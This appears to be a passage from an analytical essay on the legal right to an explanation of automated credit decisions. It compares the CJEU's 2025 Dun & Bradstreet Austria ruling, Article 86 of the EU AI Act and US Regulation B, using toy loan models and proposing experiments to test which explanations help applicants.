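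The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025, and its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must also enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

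The judgment rejects both handing over an algorithm and describing every step in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. A company therefore can't meet its duty with the text of Program A or a complete record of what Program B did. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), a law firm's summary, goes further than the press release and describes the duty as one to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. A company may well have to say a good deal about a formula, but the formula alone doesn't meet the duty.

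The ruling moves the law a long way from the 2017 reading. The right of access still refers to "the logic involved", but the Court applied those words to a decision already taken about one person. The customer's good score suggests why the words "actually applied" matter. A general account of how agencies calculate scores could be accurate without explaining why someone with a good score was refused a €10 phone contract.

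Companies often object that an explanation would give away trade secrets. Austria's data protection act addressed this in Section 4(6), according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court held that a country may not have a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this review as in camera, meaning it is held in private.

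Suppose the bank rejected the loan applicant automatically. It might write: "We considered your income, debts, credit history and whether you had a guarantor. Your low debts and clean history counted in your favour. We refused the loan because your income was insufficient and you had no guarantor. We would have approved it if you had had either a sufficient income or a guarantor." This letter gives the sufficient reason and both minimum changes, and it lists all the data used, so it plausibly meets the Court's standard.

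A letter that mentioned only the guarantor probably would not. If a clerk had mistakenly recorded the applicant's income as insufficient, the applicant would look for a guarantor and never learn that there was an error to challenge. A single counterfactual can be good advice but a poor basis for a complaint. Shapley values would include income, but "income −5/12" is hard to understand without a lot of help.

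It is unclear whether an account of the "procedure" has to be faithful to the mechanism. The sample letter is true whether the bank runs Program A or Program B. If the bank ran Program B and added to the letter that income counts double, the letter would be faithful to the model's behaviour but not to its mechanism. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out such a letter. But the purpose of the duty suggests that it would be enough, because an applicant can challenge the rejection equally well with either account.

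Suppose the applicant did have a guarantor, but a clerk typed 2 instead of 1 in that field. Program A would approve the loan, but Program B would reject it because it accepts only a 1. If the applicant learned that a guarantor would have changed the result, they could reply at once that they had one. An engineer would then have to find out why the program ignored the entry.

The ruling also leaves authorities to decide case by case how much a company may keep secret. The sample letter reveals the bank's decision for 6 of the 16 possible applications. A rival who collected enough such letters could reconstruct the bank's whole policy, though not the program behind it. The bank could hardly object, since it uses only four features, but a lender that uses hundreds might argue that extensive counterfactuals would gradually reveal its model.

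### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation of individual decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the loan model is the type of system covered.

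Explaining the system's role in a decision is a new kind of explanation, because it concerns the bank rather than the model. The applicant might learn that the model recommended rejection and that a loan officer, who could have overruled it, took two minutes to accept the recommendation. Analysing the model's behaviour or its circuits would not reveal this.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly, treating a score as a decision in itself if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it will probably add least for fully automated refusals and most where a person makes the final choice.

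For the rejected applicant, "the main elements of the decision" would plausibly be insufficient income and the missing guarantor, together with a sentence on what the officer did. If the officer had rejected the application because a document looked forged, the model's sufficient reason would not be a main element of the decision, even though it would still be true of the model. Article 86 doesn't mention changes that would have led to approval, and it gives no further test for whether an explanation without them is "clear and meaningful".

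Applicants can probably use the right from 2 August 2026, though the date is hard to state with certainty. The Act as a whole applies from that day, with exceptions that Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out in their amended form. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). For creditworthiness systems and others on the same list, three sections of Chapter III now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amending law did not postpone. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* agree that the rules it did not postpone apply from August 2026.

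Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The text of the two laws doesn't settle whether the right already has effect. One can argue that it does, because Article 86 simply refers to a list of high-risk uses that already exists, or that it doesn't, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

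According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A private bank that kept using the same loan model might therefore not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, even in 2028. If the bank raised the threshold from 3 to 4, someone would have to decide whether that was a significant design change.

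### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that turns down a consumer must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, normally within 30 days. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Regulation B expressly says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason, so a lender could not lawfully answer only "your score was 2 and you needed 3".

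The official commentary on Regulation B comes closer to a formal definition than either European rule does. For a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. To find the principal factors, the commentary suggests looking for those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

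Both methods are easy to try on the loan model if all 16 possible applicants are equally common. Four of them only just pass, with a score of 3. Three of these have sufficient income and one other favourable feature, and the fourth has every favourable feature except sufficient income.

| Factor | Rejected applicant's points | Average, all 16 | Average, the four who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
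| Guarantor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean history | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either way, the applicant is below average on income and the guarantor and above average on the rest. The bank should list those two reasons, which together are also the applicant's sufficient reason. The differences between the first two columns of figures are −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. These are exactly the Shapley values of the applicant's score, so the commentary's method is a feature attribution when the model adds up points.

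An applicant who fixes a problem on such a list may still be refused. For someone with none of the four favourable features, insufficient income is the largest shortfall, but a pay rise would bring the score only to 2, and the bank would refuse again. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone, let alone what would reverse the decision. A US notice can therefore satisfy the rule and leave out the most useful information in the sample letter, that either change would have been enough.

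Program B awards no points, so the bank couldn't apply the two methods to it directly. It could apply them to the weighted sum that gives the same verdicts, and would still name factors the program used. Large models are harder to handle because they have no equivalent sum, and attribution methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found. The commentary doesn't specify which method identifies the principal reason when two conflict.

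The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders still have to give specific reasons when they base credit decisions on complex algorithms. A second circular, from 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample forms if it didn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn.

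The circulars only interpreted the duty, so it still applies now that they have been withdrawn. But lenders and applicants no longer have an official statement of how it applies to machine learning. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has explained to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

The bureau also amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. But one affects how useful those notices are, because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the new rule severely weakens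 the bureau's fair lending enforcement. Comparing outcomes between groups, as Krishnan suggested, can still reveal a disparity, but under the amended regulation it no longer establishes a violation by itself. Evidence about what a lender's model uses may therefore matter more, and a list of principal reasons provides very little of that evidence.

### What would show that one kind of explanation serves people better

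None of these rules is based on a demonstration that the required explanation works. A useful experiment would give people the same refusal and randomly assign them different explanations: the principal reasons, every minimum change that would reverse the decision, a short description of the whole policy, a combination of these, or no explanation. It would have to measure several outcomes separately, because the explanations could easily rank differently on each.

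For loan applicants, the outcome to measure is whether they take a step that actually leads to approval, and how much money or effort it takes. Explanations of the single decision should do well at first, but they may not apply once an applicant's circumstances change. Suppose the rejected applicant gets a better-paid job and also takes on heavy debt. The new score is 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is enough for approval. A description of the whole policy covers this case, but the letter about the original refusal doesn't. So a different explanation might do better in an experiment that followed people for a year than in one that questioned them after five minutes.

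To test whether an explanation helps applicants contest a refusal, researchers could plant errors in some of the files and count how many people find them. They would also have to count unfounded complaints, since an explanation that made everyone suspicious would lead people to report every error too. A third measure, for loan officers, is how often they overrule the model when it is wrong and accept its decision when it is right. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. In the apartment study, the people who could predict the model best were not the ones who caught its mistakes.

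Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them would not be enough, because a false explanation can satisfy them too. The setting of the test also matters. Rogha repeats Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, which separates tests in a real application, simplified tests with people, and formal measures that involve no people. Most evidence so far comes from simplified tests, in which online workers decide about strangers and lose nothing by being wrong. A trial with a lender's own applicants would be much more convincing, and lenders could run one by varying the refusal letters they already send.

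The small studies so far suggest that the best explanation depends on the task. If so, a rule that names one form of explanation will fail some of the people it is meant to protect, and it would be better to let applicants say whether they want to correct an error, contest the policy or apply again. If descriptions of the whole policy instead proved better on every measure, the law would require the wrong kind of explanation, since all three rules now centre on the individual decision. If explanations of the single decision proved better throughout, lawmakers could set aside "the logic involved" and specify a short list of reasons and changes.
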